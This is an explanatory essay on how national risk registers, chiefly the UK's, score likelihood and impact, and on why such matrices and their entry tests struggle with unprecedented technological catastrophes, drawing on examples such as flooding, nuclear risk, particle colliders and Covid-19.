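# Why likelihood-consequence matrices struggle with unprecedented technological catastrophes

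## How a national risk register scores its risks

A national risk register is a government's deliberately broad list of the emergencies it plans for, with a scenario and a set of scores for each. Floods, pandemics, cyber attacks, train crashes and power failures draw on the same officials and stockpiles, and often the same emergency services, so planners need a way to compare them. They usually use a risk matrix, a grid that places each risk by likelihood category and impact category. The matrix works best when there are many past events and the future resembles the past, because officials can then count events, estimate from them and check the estimates. They have no past events to count for an unprecedented catastrophe, meaning a disaster of a kind and scale with no recorded instance. A new technology could cause one, and how much of the method still works in that case depends on what goes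 into the scores.

The United Kingdom is a convenient example because it describes its procedure in public. The current edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. It is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment and is intended for emergency professionals, businesses and voluntary organisations. The register contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK Government's companion for newcomers. Seven risks are new this year, including cyber attacks on water infrastructure and interference in democracy. Disruption to Russian gas supplies was removed because the country now depends less on them. In its press release for the launch, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), the Cabinet Office (the department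 at the centre of the UK government) described the register as a planning tool and not a prediction.

The register supports an all-hazards approach, in which planners prepare for every kind of emergency within one system and pay special attention to the consequences that many emergencies share. A storm, a cyber attack and a technical fault can each leave a city without electricity, and a hospital needs the same generators in all three cases. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023), the edition that set out the present method, acknowledges that no assessment will identify every possible risk, so it covers a representative range as a "cause-agnostic basis" for planning. Each entry therefore represents a group of similar emergencies as well as the one it describes.

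### From a hazard to a scenario

Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), a department or other government body owns each risk and must assess its likelihood and impact. A risk must first be plausible enough to be included. A methodology paper from an earlier round, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), generally required a probability of at least 1 in 100,000 in the coming year or, for attacks, credible evidence of intent, capability and vulnerability.

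The assessors then need a specific scenario to score, since "flooding" could mean anything from a flooded cellar to a flooded city. They use a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst version of a risk that they judge plausible after excluding highly unlikely versions. In the 2026 scenario for a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, up to half the population falls ill with symptoms. Assessors have to judge which versions are too unlikely to include, and for events that nobody has yet seen, that judgement has a large effect on the assessment before any scoring starts.

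*Fluvial flooding*, the Cabinet Office's online entry for river flooding in the 2023 edition, describes a scenario in which rivers overtop their defences at night in a large urban area after two weeks of sustained rain. Some banks and walls give way. A large number of people need evacuating, many of them vulnerable, and homes and businesses lose electricity and telecoms for days or weeks. The entry also describes a milder variation with fewer breaches and a worse one in which severe surface water flooding hits ground that is already saturated. According to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review*, such variations followed a Royal Academy of Engineering review. The matrix does not plot these variations separately. Officials score an additional scenario only where a different version of a risk would have substantially different impacts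 or need significantly different planning. Flooding has three scored scenarios, for coasts, rivers and surface water.

### The likelihood axis

Likelihood in the register means the chance that a specific scenario happens at least once within a set period. Rivers overflow somewhere in Britain most winters, but those ordinary floods do not count towards the likelihood score of a flood scenario.

Both axes run from 1 to 5. The table shows the likelihood bands, which the government kept in 2026, beside two of the impact indicators it published in 2023. Likelihood and impact are scored independently, so a risk's two scores can come from different rows.

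| Score | Likelihood within the period | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

These scales are logarithmic. Each closed likelihood band has an upper limit five times that of the band below it, the bands for deaths grow by about the same factor, and the cost bands grow by ten. The government chose unequal steps so that very unequal risks would fit on one chart. The top and bottom likelihood bands are each open at one end. The top band starts at just 25% because everything in the register is fairly unlikely. The bottom band has no lower limit, so scenarios with a one in 600 chance and a one in 10,000 chance both score 1.

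The register assesses likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards but over two years for malicious acts, because hostile threats change faster. If the chance is the same every year, a likelihood of 1 to 5% over five years is about 0.2 to 1% a year, or one event every 100 to 500 years. Over two years, the same band is about 0.5 to 2.5% a year, or one event every 40 to 200 years. A terrorist plot therefore has about two and a half times the annual probability of an industrial accident at the same point in the band.

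Owners also produce the two kinds of number differently. For accidents and natural hazards, they use data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious acts, they weigh an attacker's intent against the attacker's capability and the target's vulnerability, then convert the result into a percentage using the "yardstick" of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a standard scale that ties phrases such as "highly unlikely" to ranges of probability. The yardstick's lowest phrase, "remote chance", covers 0 to 5%, a range the register divides into three bands. An analyst who could justify only "remote chance" would still have to choose a score of 1, 2 or 3.

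### The impact axis

Impact covers harm to human welfare (including deaths, casualties and the need for evacuation and shelter), behaviour (including public outrage), essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Assessors score each of these seven categories from 0 to 5, based on the scope, scale and duration of the harm the scenario could foreseeably cause. They concentrate on harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad.

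In 2023 the UK Government wrote only that it "combined" the seven scores into one, without publishing the rule. In the 2026 guide it describes the overall score as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven, which suggests that one very high score can place a risk high on the grid even if the other six are low.

A risk's score can change greatly through analysis alone. In the 2023 matrix, a failure of water infrastructure with loss of drinking water had an impact of 1, the lowest grade. In 2026 it has an impact of 5 and shares a cell with the pandemic. The government attributes the change to further analysis, which found much more significant effects on essential services than it had previously anticipated. Britain had not suffered a national water failure in between. The later assessors believe the earlier score was an underestimate, even though the sector has engineers, operators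 and decades of records.

### Who challenges the scores

Panels from industry, local bodies, charities and universities review the risks with specialists inside government, partly to catch such errors and guard against groupthink. The full 2022 assessment drew on hundreds of experts and, by the government's count, 25,000 pieces of data.

In 2023 the UK Government listed the reviewers' tasks, which are to add to or clarify the owner's material, identify areas of uncertainty, help resolve inconsistencies in the impact scores, help communicate impact better, and point out long-term trends. The list does not mention likelihood, and the review groups were called "thematic impact review groups". Reviewers can presumably still question a probability as an area of uncertainty. But the formal review focuses more on impact, so a likelihood with little data behind it probably depends more on the department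 that proposed it.

Assessors also give each score a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis, and outside events that might change the score. Each risk has its own chart, where lines extending from the plotted dot show the uncertainty. The overall matrix omits these lines and shows each risk only as an identifying number in a cell.

### Where river flooding lands

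The 2026 matrix places river flooding (risk 53b) at impact 4 ("significant") and likelihood 3, a 1 to 5% chance over five years. It was in the same cell in 2023, as risk 51b. An impact of 4 means 201 to 1,000 deaths, a cost in the billions of pounds, or comparable harm of another kind. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these determined flooding's score, because the Cabinet Office entry mentions "casualties and fatalities" but gives no toll or cost.

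The same cell also contains coastal and surface water flooding, heatwaves, shortfalls in gas supply, conventional attacks on infrastructure, and a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve the UK or its allies. Hydrologists can check a flood estimate against long records of rainfall and river levels, but nobody has a comparable record of nuclear miscalculations. The grid still places both risks in the same cell, which does not show how either score was reached.

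### What planners do with the cell

A risk's cell in the matrix mainly determines its priority. The plan for it is based on the scenario, and for flooding that plan is quite specific. The Flood Forecasting Centre aims to give at least three days' warning of river floods. The Environment Agency leads on preparedness and has temporary barriers and mobile pumps, and more than 100 specialist rescue teams are available across the country. Local resilience forums, which are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies in each area, coordinate evacuation and shelter.

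Catastrophic risks, those with an impact score of 5, get extra attention from central government. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK Government reports that the Cabinet Office has written an internal operational plan for each one, with indicative thresholds at which it would take over the response from the lead department.

For everything else, and for emergencies missing from the list, the country relies on generic capabilities. Planners start from consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties, contaminated ground or the loss of critical services, and build stockpiles and response teams that would be useful whatever the cause. This planning hardly depends on the likelihood of any single risk, so it is the part of the system best suited to surprises. It still depends on the consequences being familiar, since field hospitals and water tankers help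 only if an unforeseen disaster injures people and cuts off water on roughly the scale that someone planned for.

### The same grid elsewhere

Other levels of British government use copies of the grid. *SRF CRR Matrix* (2025), from the local resilience forum Staffordshire Prepared, has the same five likelihood bands and a colour key that runs from low to critical. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) takes a similar approach to health threats in England over a five-year span.

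Other countries commonly use a two-axis design too, but their scales vary. European Commission guidelines of 2010 recommended a matrix of likelihood and impact to member states, and the Dutch and Swiss national risk assessments both plot scenarios this way. The Swiss assess deliberate attacks by their plausibility, while the British express the likelihood of attacks as a percentage and plot them on the same matrix as floods. Because bands, time spans and measures of harm differ, a score of 4 in one country is not equivalent to a 4 in another. Lessons from Britain about the logic of the matrix probably apply elsewhere better than lessons about any particular cell.

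### Acute and chronic risks

The register scores only acute risks, which in UK usage are sudden events that need an emergency response, such as a major fire, a flood or a terrorist attack. It leaves out chronic risks, which are long-term challenges that erode the economy, security or way of life. The government's examples include climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of artificial intelligence. The distinction depends more on the form the harm takes than on its subject. Animal disease, for example, is on the government's list of chronic risks, while a major outbreak of foot and mouth disease is an acute risk with an impact of 4.

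Officials took chronic risks out of the register in 2023 and now assess them in a separate document, the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) explains that chronic risks are systemic and enduring, which makes "traditional probabilistic impact assessments" less effective. Instead of giving each risk a probability and a score, the separate process uses futures and systems thinking to study possible long-run developments and how they affect one another. The 2025 list has 26 chronic risks under seven themes.

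The two assessments connect because risk owners must give evidence at every update of how chronic risks show up in acute events or make them worse. Climate change, for example, has no cell of its own, but it makes the rain that causes river floods more frequent, so the owner of the flood entry has to allow for it when choosing between the 1 to 5% likelihood band and the one above.

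## Estimating likelihood when nothing comparable has happened

When officials choose between two likelihood bands for river flooding, they can look up how often rivers have flooded and then allow for a changing climate. The US National Risk Index takes this approach about as far as it goes. The index is a public tool from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) that compares American counties and neighbourhoods by their risk from 18 natural hazards. For each hazard, FEMA calculates an expected loss, meaning probability multiplied by harm, in dollars a year:

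expected annual loss = exposure × annualised frequency × historic loss ratio

Exposure is the value of the buildings, people and crops that the hazard could hit. Annualised frequency is how often the hazard strikes the area in a year, which FEMA takes mostly from historical data. The historic loss ratio is the share of exposed value that past events have typically destroyed. Suppose a county has $5 billion of buildings on a flood plain, a serious flood comes about once in 50 years, and past floods destroyed 2% of the exposed value. The expected annual loss is $5 billion × 0.02 × 0.02, or $2 million.

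Two of the three inputs come from past events, so the formula doesn't work for a hazard that has never occurred. FEMA left out subsidence because it had no national public dataset, and dam failures because they are not natural hazards. It also warns users that they can't use the index to predict future outcomes.

Even with good records, the results depend on the analysts' choices. *Disaster Risk* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report, found that FEMA had checked its loss estimates against documented losses but had not consistently run sensitivity analyses, which show how much a result changes when an input or assumption does. In late 2025, FEMA replaced the data behind its social vulnerability scores, which adjust the loss figures for how hard a disaster would hit a community. More than half of counties got a different vulnerability value, and FEMA did not test how this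 affected their overall risk scores. The Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent, accepted GAO's recommendations to give users better guidance and collect their feedback. It rejected a third, on consistent sensitivity analysis, partly because it plans no regular updates to the data.

### What an empty record allows

An event that has never happened has a historical frequency of zero, but few planners would want to enter zero on a register. A run of years without the event puts some limit on how likely it can be. If the event has a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). The usual convention is to reject any rate that makes this chance less than 5%. The highest remaining rate is about 3/T a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one event in the next five years is 1 − e^(−15/T).

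No one has used a nuclear weapon in war for roughly 80 years. At 95% confidence, the highest annual probability consistent with that record is about 3.7%, or 17% over five years. The table gives the same limit for other periods, alongside the likelihood bands in the UK risk register.

| Event-free years | Highest five-year probability still allowed (95% confidence) | UK likelihood scores still possible |
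|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 1 to 5 |
| 80 | 17% | 1 to 4 |
| 300 | 4.9% | 1 to 3 |
| 1,500 | 0.99% | 1 or 2 |
| 7,500 | just under 0.2% | 1 |

Eighty years without a catastrophe rule out only the highest likelihood band, and four years rule out almost nothing. A clean record would have to last 7,500 years to support a likelihood score of 1, and no technology has existed in a stable form for that long. Showing that a risk falls below the UK's earlier threshold for inclusion, 1 in 100,000 a year, would take about 300,000 years. An official who gives a new technology a score of 1 must be relying on something other than its clean record.

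The limit is also not a best estimate. To get one, an analyst has to assume which rates were plausible before looking at the record, and when the record contains no events, that assumption strongly affects the result. Two analysts can reason correctly from the same 80 years without an event and reach different scores. One who treats every rate as equally plausible at the outset gets a five-year probability of about 6%, which scores 4. One who uses the Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that favours low rates, gets about 3%, which scores 3.

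All of this assumes a constant rate. If the rate is rising, years without a disaster are even weaker evidence about future risk. Even at a constant rate, the record usually contains no instance of a rare event. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) gives the example of asteroids of a size that has a 0.004 probability of hitting the Earth each year. A century of observation would include no such impact about two times in three. No record we can consult will ever include a disaster that killed everyone, because no one would have survived to consult it.

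### Physical models and analogies

Knowledge of a mechanism can sometimes make up for a lack of past events. Astronomers can judge whether a particular asteroid will hit the Earth without a list of past collisions, because they have a well-tested theory of gravity and can measure the asteroid's position and velocity. Switzerland uses this kind of knowledge where it exists. According to the *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026), the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection takes preliminary likelihoods for earthquakes and heat waves from models, for solar storms from the scientific literature, and for nuclear power plant accidents from expert committees. Expert panels then confirm or change these figures. Where a scenario has no preliminary estimate, the panel's judgement is the only source.

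A model needs a theory that has held up in tests, measurements to feed into it and, ideally, smaller events to check it against. With a new technology, engineers may understand every component and still have no tested theory of how a failure would spread through a society. They could extend an existing model, but its results may be hard to interpret. Beard and colleagues point out that researchers did not design most climate models to assess catastrophic outcomes, so these appear as outliers, and people disagree about whether to treat them as warnings or as model failures.

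Analysts can also estimate likelihood from analogous events. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a US National Academies study ordered by Congress, examines this approach along with most of the other substitutes. Its example is missile testing. Engineers test missiles with inert payloads instead of live nuclear warheads and correct for the differences, which works because they know what the differences are.

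Analysts estimating the likelihood of an unprecedented catastrophe would have to guess how it differs from past events, and their estimates could be too high or too low. Beard and colleagues cite two researchers on biological risk who distrust the historical record for opposite reasons. The virologist Ron Fouchier argues that estimates based on past laboratory accidents are too high because safety standards have risen. David Manheim argues that estimates based on past pandemics may be too low because people now travel more and live in denser cities.

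### Fault trees and event trees

Analysts can estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened by breaking it into steps that have happened before. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. An event tree starts with a trigger, such as a false missile alarm, and works forwards through everything that might follow. Analysts multiply the probabilities of the steps that must all happen along a path, and then combine the paths. Engineers have used both kinds of tree since a 1975 study of reactor safety.

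The method needs a probability for each step, and even a short chain of steps can produce very different estimates. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk that research on making influenza viruses more transmissible starts a pandemic, and so did Fouchier. Both estimates used the same simple model, a laboratory infection followed by a failure of containment, but according to Beard and colleagues they differ by a factor of more than ten million.

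The estimate also depends on whether the steps are independent. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail and each fails once in ten demands. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a thousand demands. If a single fault, such as a power cut, also disables all three once in a hundred demands, they fail together about eleven times as often. Bayesian networks, which extend fault trees, can represent such dependencies, but the analyst must supply a probability for every link between parts of the system. Records of how a new technology behaves under stress are usually too sparse to estimate these probabilities.

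The most serious weakness is that an estimate can leave out pathways to the catastrophe. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism: Phase II*, the National Academies' 2024 follow-up to its nuclear study, states that a reliable analysis must describe, at least in principle, all the ways in which the present could lead to the bad outcome. Reactor engineers can approach this standard because they designed the reactors and have decades of faults to learn from. When people are still finding uses for a technology, the list of pathways is open-ended, and any pathway nobody thought of is in effect given a probability of zero.

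Adding detail can cause the opposite error. The National Academies committee describes an experiment in which people estimated the share of deaths that have unnatural causes. Their separate estimates for accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes added up to about 70% more than a single estimate for all unnatural causes. So a tree's estimate can be too low because the tree leaves things out, or too high because a vivid list of branches makes each one seem more likely, and readers can't tell which from the final number.

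### Near misses

Near misses give analysts more data. In the asteroid example, analysts can infer little from a century without an impact, but they could make a much better estimate by counting similar asteroids that passed close by. This works well for asteroids because the geometry is simple. If objects cross a large area at random, the share that will hit a small target in the middle depends on the relative sizes of the target and the area.

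Near misses in human systems can't be measured by geometry. An analyst who wants to use the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 has to judge how close it came to nuclear war, and historians still argue about that. People also learn from close calls. If engineers fixed the fault behind a false alarm, the alarm is weaker evidence about the present system, though a National Academies committee warns that some of the oversights behind it may remain. The records can also be poor. The committee found 13 radiological incidents in a leading terrorism database, but one person caused ten of them by mailing radioactive minerals to Japanese government offices over three days.

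Martin Hellman, who has long worked on estimating the risk of nuclear war, uses such history more loosely. He starts with an upper bound of 1% a day, which is too high because few people would then expect to survive the year, and a lower bound of one in a million a year, which seems to him too low. He then moves both bounds inwards by factors of ten until he reaches values he can't easily rule out, and arrives at about 1% a year, to an order of magnitude. If that means a factor of ten either way, the five-year probability lies between 0.5% and 41%, which spans four of the five UK bands. Hellman argues that a range this wide can still be relevant to policy. The committee thought the approach deserved more study and noted that few people had tested it.

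A new technology has few near misses, and its developers may not report the ones that occur. They may not notice them either, because recognising a near miss requires some idea of the accident that could have followed.

### Judging an attacker

British assessors turn their view of an attacker's intent and capability, and of the target's vulnerability, into a percentage. *Katastrophen und Notlagen Schweiz 2025*, the latest Swiss national risk report, instead gives attacks a plausibility class, because experience of them is limited and threats change quickly. Experts for the Federal Office for Civil Protection score the perpetrators' intent and capabilities and the feasibility of the scenario, then combine the scores into a class. The office shows attacks on a separate matrix, so readers can't compare a cyber attack with a flood by their heights on the chart. This loses the single ranking that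 a national register is supposed to give, but it avoids suggesting that the ratings for attacks and floods mean the same thing.

Judging an attacker requires an identifiable adversary with fairly stable aims. The National Academies committee considers this assumption more reasonable for states and organised groups than for lone attackers, who may be opportunistic. A new technology can make the judgement obsolete by giving a weak group a capability that only states used to have. The method also doesn't apply to accidents, such as a technology failing or spreading in a way that nobody wanted, because there is no intent to assess. For these, assessors have to use the other substitutes.

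### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Models and trees can produce very small probabilities, and there is a general reason to doubt them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe after reading a safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A that the report's argument is sound. The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of X if the argument is sound. The probability that matters is

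P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that even with a flaw the catastrophe would have a probability of just one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million. It swamps the first, and the overall probability is about a thousand times the report's figure.

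The chance that the report is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists have made such errors even when the stakes were high. In 1954 American weapons designers predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one isotope, lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

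Some people feared that particle colliders might create a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One key analysis for an American collider put the annual risk at less than two in a billion, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. The argument did contain a gap. It relied partly on the Earth's having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but no observer could ever find that their own planet had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years.

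When a risk is estimated at one in a billion, doubt about the estimate pushes it up, because nearly every other possible value is higher. For an ordinary risk, such as a flood with a 3% chance, an error could just as easily have made the estimate too high. Ord and colleagues argue that a very low estimate can still be justified, because independent arguments for the same conclusion reduce the chance that all of them fail. The 2008 safety study of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN combined three such arguments: that black holes would decay, that any that did not decay would be unable to shed their electric charge quickly, which they would have to do to be dangerous, and that the survival of stars rules out fast-growing black holes.

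The harder objection is that P(X|¬A), the probability of disaster given a flaw in the argument, is itself a guess, because learning that an argument is wrong doesn't tell anyone what is true instead. Ord and colleagues concede that it is the most difficult term to estimate and that nobody has much idea what it is for the collider. The term matters because an argument can be flawed without the collider being dangerous. Tegmark and Bostrom found a real flaw, corrected it and still concluded that the annual risk was below one in a trillion.

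The guess about how likely a disaster would be if the model is wrong can also decide its score on the UK register. Suppose a model gives a new technology a 0.01% chance of causing a certain disaster in five years, and reviewers think there is a 5% chance that the model is badly wrong. If the disaster would have a 1% chance in that case, the total is 0.06% and the score stays at 1. A 10% chance would bring the total to 0.5% and the score to 2, and a 50% chance would bring them to 2.5% and 3. A flood model's estimate of 3%, with the same 5% chance of error and a 10% chance of flooding if the model is wrong, would rise only to about 3.4%, and the score would not change.

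The formula is therefore a good reason to distrust extremely small probabilities but a poor way of finding better ones. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which is about how courts should handle such experiments, gives an example. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the two physicists behind the 2008 study, spoke at a conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster. Nobody can be that confident in a chain of human reasoning, even if the physics is right. This doubt has much less effect on a risk register, because the lowest likelihood band covers everything under 0.2%. It moves a risk to a higher band only if the chance of a flaw in the reasoning and the chance of disaster given that flaw are both fairly large, as they may well be for a poorly understood technology.

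### How far official figures have moved

National assessments have changed drastically even for natural hazards that scientists have long studied. Switzerland put the chance of a severe solar storm, one strong enough to disrupt electrical systems, at 1 in 80 a year in 2015 and at 1 in 1,700 in 2020. These figures come from a 2023 comparison by Kevin Kohler, which Nick Wilson and a co-author discuss in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. On the UK scale, the five-year probability fell from about 6% to 0.3%, which lowered the score from 4 to 2. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection attributed the drop to new scientific findings. Wilson and his co-author attribute it to a new mathematical analysis of storm intensity, and they say later evidence from radiocarbon in tree rings suggests that large storms may be much more common than scientists had thought.

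National estimates for volcanic eruptions vary by a similar amount. The Swiss estimated a probability of 1 in 70,000 that an eruption would affect them, while the British figure was 1 in 20 to 1 in 4. Some of that gap must come from definitions, since the British range is identical to the 5–25% band and may cover several years. Britain is also closer to Iceland's volcanoes. But if the Swiss figure is annual and the British one covers five years, they still differ by a factor of at least 700. Kohler's *National Risk Assessments of Cross-Border Risks* (2023), which compares nine European countries, also found notable differences in likelihood and impact for pandemics, nuclear accidents and power shortages, even though the countries' risk profiles for these hazards are correlated.

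These hazards have geological deposits, satellite measurements and centuries of written records, so estimates for a new technology are probably no steadier. They may look steadier because no new data will arrive to force a revision.

### What the reviews conclude

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard that might threaten civilisation or human survival. They informally rated each estimation method for rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness in policy and communication.

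| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Structured expert panels | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

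In one review of estimation methods, no method did well on everything, and the best-rated ones were the hardest to use. This trade-off matters more than the exact ratings, which are the judgements of three researchers. The reviewers also found that people in the field often keep citing poorly made estimates when better ones exist. About 45% of the sources, including every one on artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. The reviewers want researchers to use structured expert panels more, because these have procedures for testing and combining opinions.

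A risk should not be ignored just because estimates of its likelihood rely on opinion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how the public should weigh warnings about AI, compares them with the warnings engineers gave before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Imprecise and contested expert probabilities are normal in risk management, and decision-makers have to work with them when doing nothing is itself a choice. This is a good argument for acting on rough numbers, but a weaker one for plotting them in the same matrix cell as a flood estimate.

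The National Academies committee was more sceptical of broad questions about risk than of the methods used to answer them. It found little direct evidence about the probability of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism, and noted that analysts often have only expert judgement. Given this uncertainty, it considered the policy relevance of an overall risk estimate unclear. It saw more value in narrower questions, such as whether a detector at a border crossing would pick up a given level of radiation, or which nuclear facilities inspectors should visit and how often. It also concluded that comparing the risk under different options may help a decision maker more than an absolute figure, although analysts usually need some absolute figure to start from. A register entry requires an absolute probability for a whole scenario, which is closer to the overall estimate the committee questioned than to the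 narrower questions it favoured.

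## How unprecedented risks are left out before scoring

Before assessors can score a scenario, someone has to decide that it belongs in the register. British officials' rules for this decision require evidence, so unprecedented catastrophes have trouble meeting them.

### The entry tests

The fullest public account of the rules is the methodology paper that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry obtained and released, which sets out four tests. A scenario must count as a civil emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 or otherwise seriously threaten national security. It must be a credible possibility within two years, which generally means an annual probability of at least 1 in 100,000 or, for an attack, evidence of a credible attacker. It must do considerable harm and be hard to respond to. It should also represent a type of risk without closely duplicating another entry's consequences.

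Departments propose new risks and cite their evidence, and a cross-government steering group discusses the proposals. Officials put a scenario "under review" if, for example, its probability is below the threshold, its impact is too small to challenge central government, or there is too little evidence to assess it.

In that list of reasons, officials give 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%, but it is 0.001%. They presumably meant the fraction, because it appears twice in the paper and the percentage only once. Anyone who applied the percentage would be using a threshold of one in ten million, which is 100 times lower.

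The threshold is low. A probability of 1 in 100,000 a year comes to 0.005% over five years, which is a fortieth of the upper limit of the lowest likelihood band. The requirement for evidence is harder to meet. A department has to show that a risk is above the threshold to include it, but can leave it out without showing that it is below. No new technology has a clean record long enough to show that its risk is below the threshold, yet the risk is left out when there is no good evidence either way.

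Some of these rules have changed. In its January 2025 response to the inquiry, the UK government describes the assessment as covering the next two to five years. It is less clear whether the 1 in 100,000 threshold still applies. The government's website for the 2023 register describes the entry test in terms of substantial national impact, and its 2026 guide gives no minimum probability when explaining how officials identify risks. Officials may still use one in the classified assessment. The removal of chronic risks in 2023 added another filter, which the Cabinet Office justified as a way to keep the register usable for emergency planners.

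### When a guess decides what gets planned for

Sam Hilton set out the main criticism of these tests in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, submitted to a parliamentary committee in February 2021. Hilton, a research affiliate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, drew on interviews with a dozen current and former civil servants. Hilton argues that a probability threshold is useful only when there is a probability to compare with it, and that any probability given to an unprecedented risk is speculative. Officials who apply the threshold to such a risk are therefore deciding whether the country plans for it on the basis of speculation.

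The starting point is correct for accidents and natural hazards, but attacks can be included without a numerical estimate, so an untried form of attack could still qualify. The claim about speculation is also well supported. Two estimates as far apart as those for the influenza research can easily fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

Uncertainty tends to push a probability above a threshold as low as 1 in 100,000 a year. Suppose assessors think there is a 99% chance that a new technology can't cause a certain disaster, and a 1% chance that it can, at an average rate of once a century. Their overall probability is 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the threshold. Assessors who calculated probabilities this way would include many speculative risks. To exclude them, they would have to treat a missing estimate as a low one, or separately require enough evidence for an assessment. That evidence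 requirement probably excludes more unprecedented catastrophes than the threshold does. It is also hard to drop, because a register that included everything with a 1% chance of being possible would be too long to use.

Hilton also objects that a two-year outlook excludes risks that are unlikely now but growing, such as those from new technologies. Disinformation had been a trend for years, but it entered the register only in 2020, after it led to attacks on 5G phone masts. Hilton's other objection is that assessors relied heavily on recent events. They added volcanic ash in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, although records from the 1700s suggested that such an event was highly probable. The five-year outlook for accidents and natural hazards only partly meets the first objection, because a technology may take decades to mature.

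Hilton also considers the threshold lax by the standards of other regulators. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, asked nuclear power stations to keep the risk of death to any one member of the public below about 1 in 100,000 a year. The comparison is inexact because the two standards match only for a disaster that kills everyone. A disaster with the same annual probability that killed 1% of the population would expose each person to an annual risk of 1 in 10 million.

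### Why officials keep the list short

The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) defends its list of risks as deliberately incomplete. Officials expect generic capabilities to provide "some degree of preparedness against unforeseen risks".

Officials do this through planning assumptions, which are figures for the worst level of each consequence that many emergencies share. In a Cabinet Office example with made-up numbers, an industrial accident causes 200 casualties, a terrorist attack 400, a flood 1,000 and public disorder 50. Planners take the highest figure and prepare for 1,000 casualties, whatever the cause. A fifth entry with 300 casualties would add paperwork without changing the planning assumption, which is a good reason to reject near-duplicates.

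The same example shows why generic planning works best for disasters on a familiar scale. Planners take their maximum from the listed scenarios, so an omitted disaster with 50,000 casualties has no effect on that maximum.

### The Covid-19 case

Covid-19 tested this defence. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) shows that, from 2005 until the eve of Covid-19, government assessments described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency risk. In 2018 officials told the new health secretary, Matt Hancock, that the likelihood was 3% a year, or about 14% over five years, because there had been three pandemics in the 20th century.

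The assessments' only two reasonable worst-case scenarios for human infectious disease were pandemic influenza and an emerging infectious disease, meaning a new or newly spreading infection other than influenza.

| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: casualties | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
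| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The government gave the public an even lower figure. In the 2017 register, Hilton notes, it wrote that emerging infectious diseases could cause up to 100 deaths. By the time of Hilton's evidence, Covid-19 had killed more than 100,000 people in the UK.

Both scenarios came from choices about what to treat as representative. For the emerging disease, the Department of Health and Social Care based its scenario only on the 2002–03 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). In 2013, its expert committee on dangerous pathogens had called an event of that kind likely, but had warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The department kept the scenario but dropped the warning, and the assessment included no larger outbreak.

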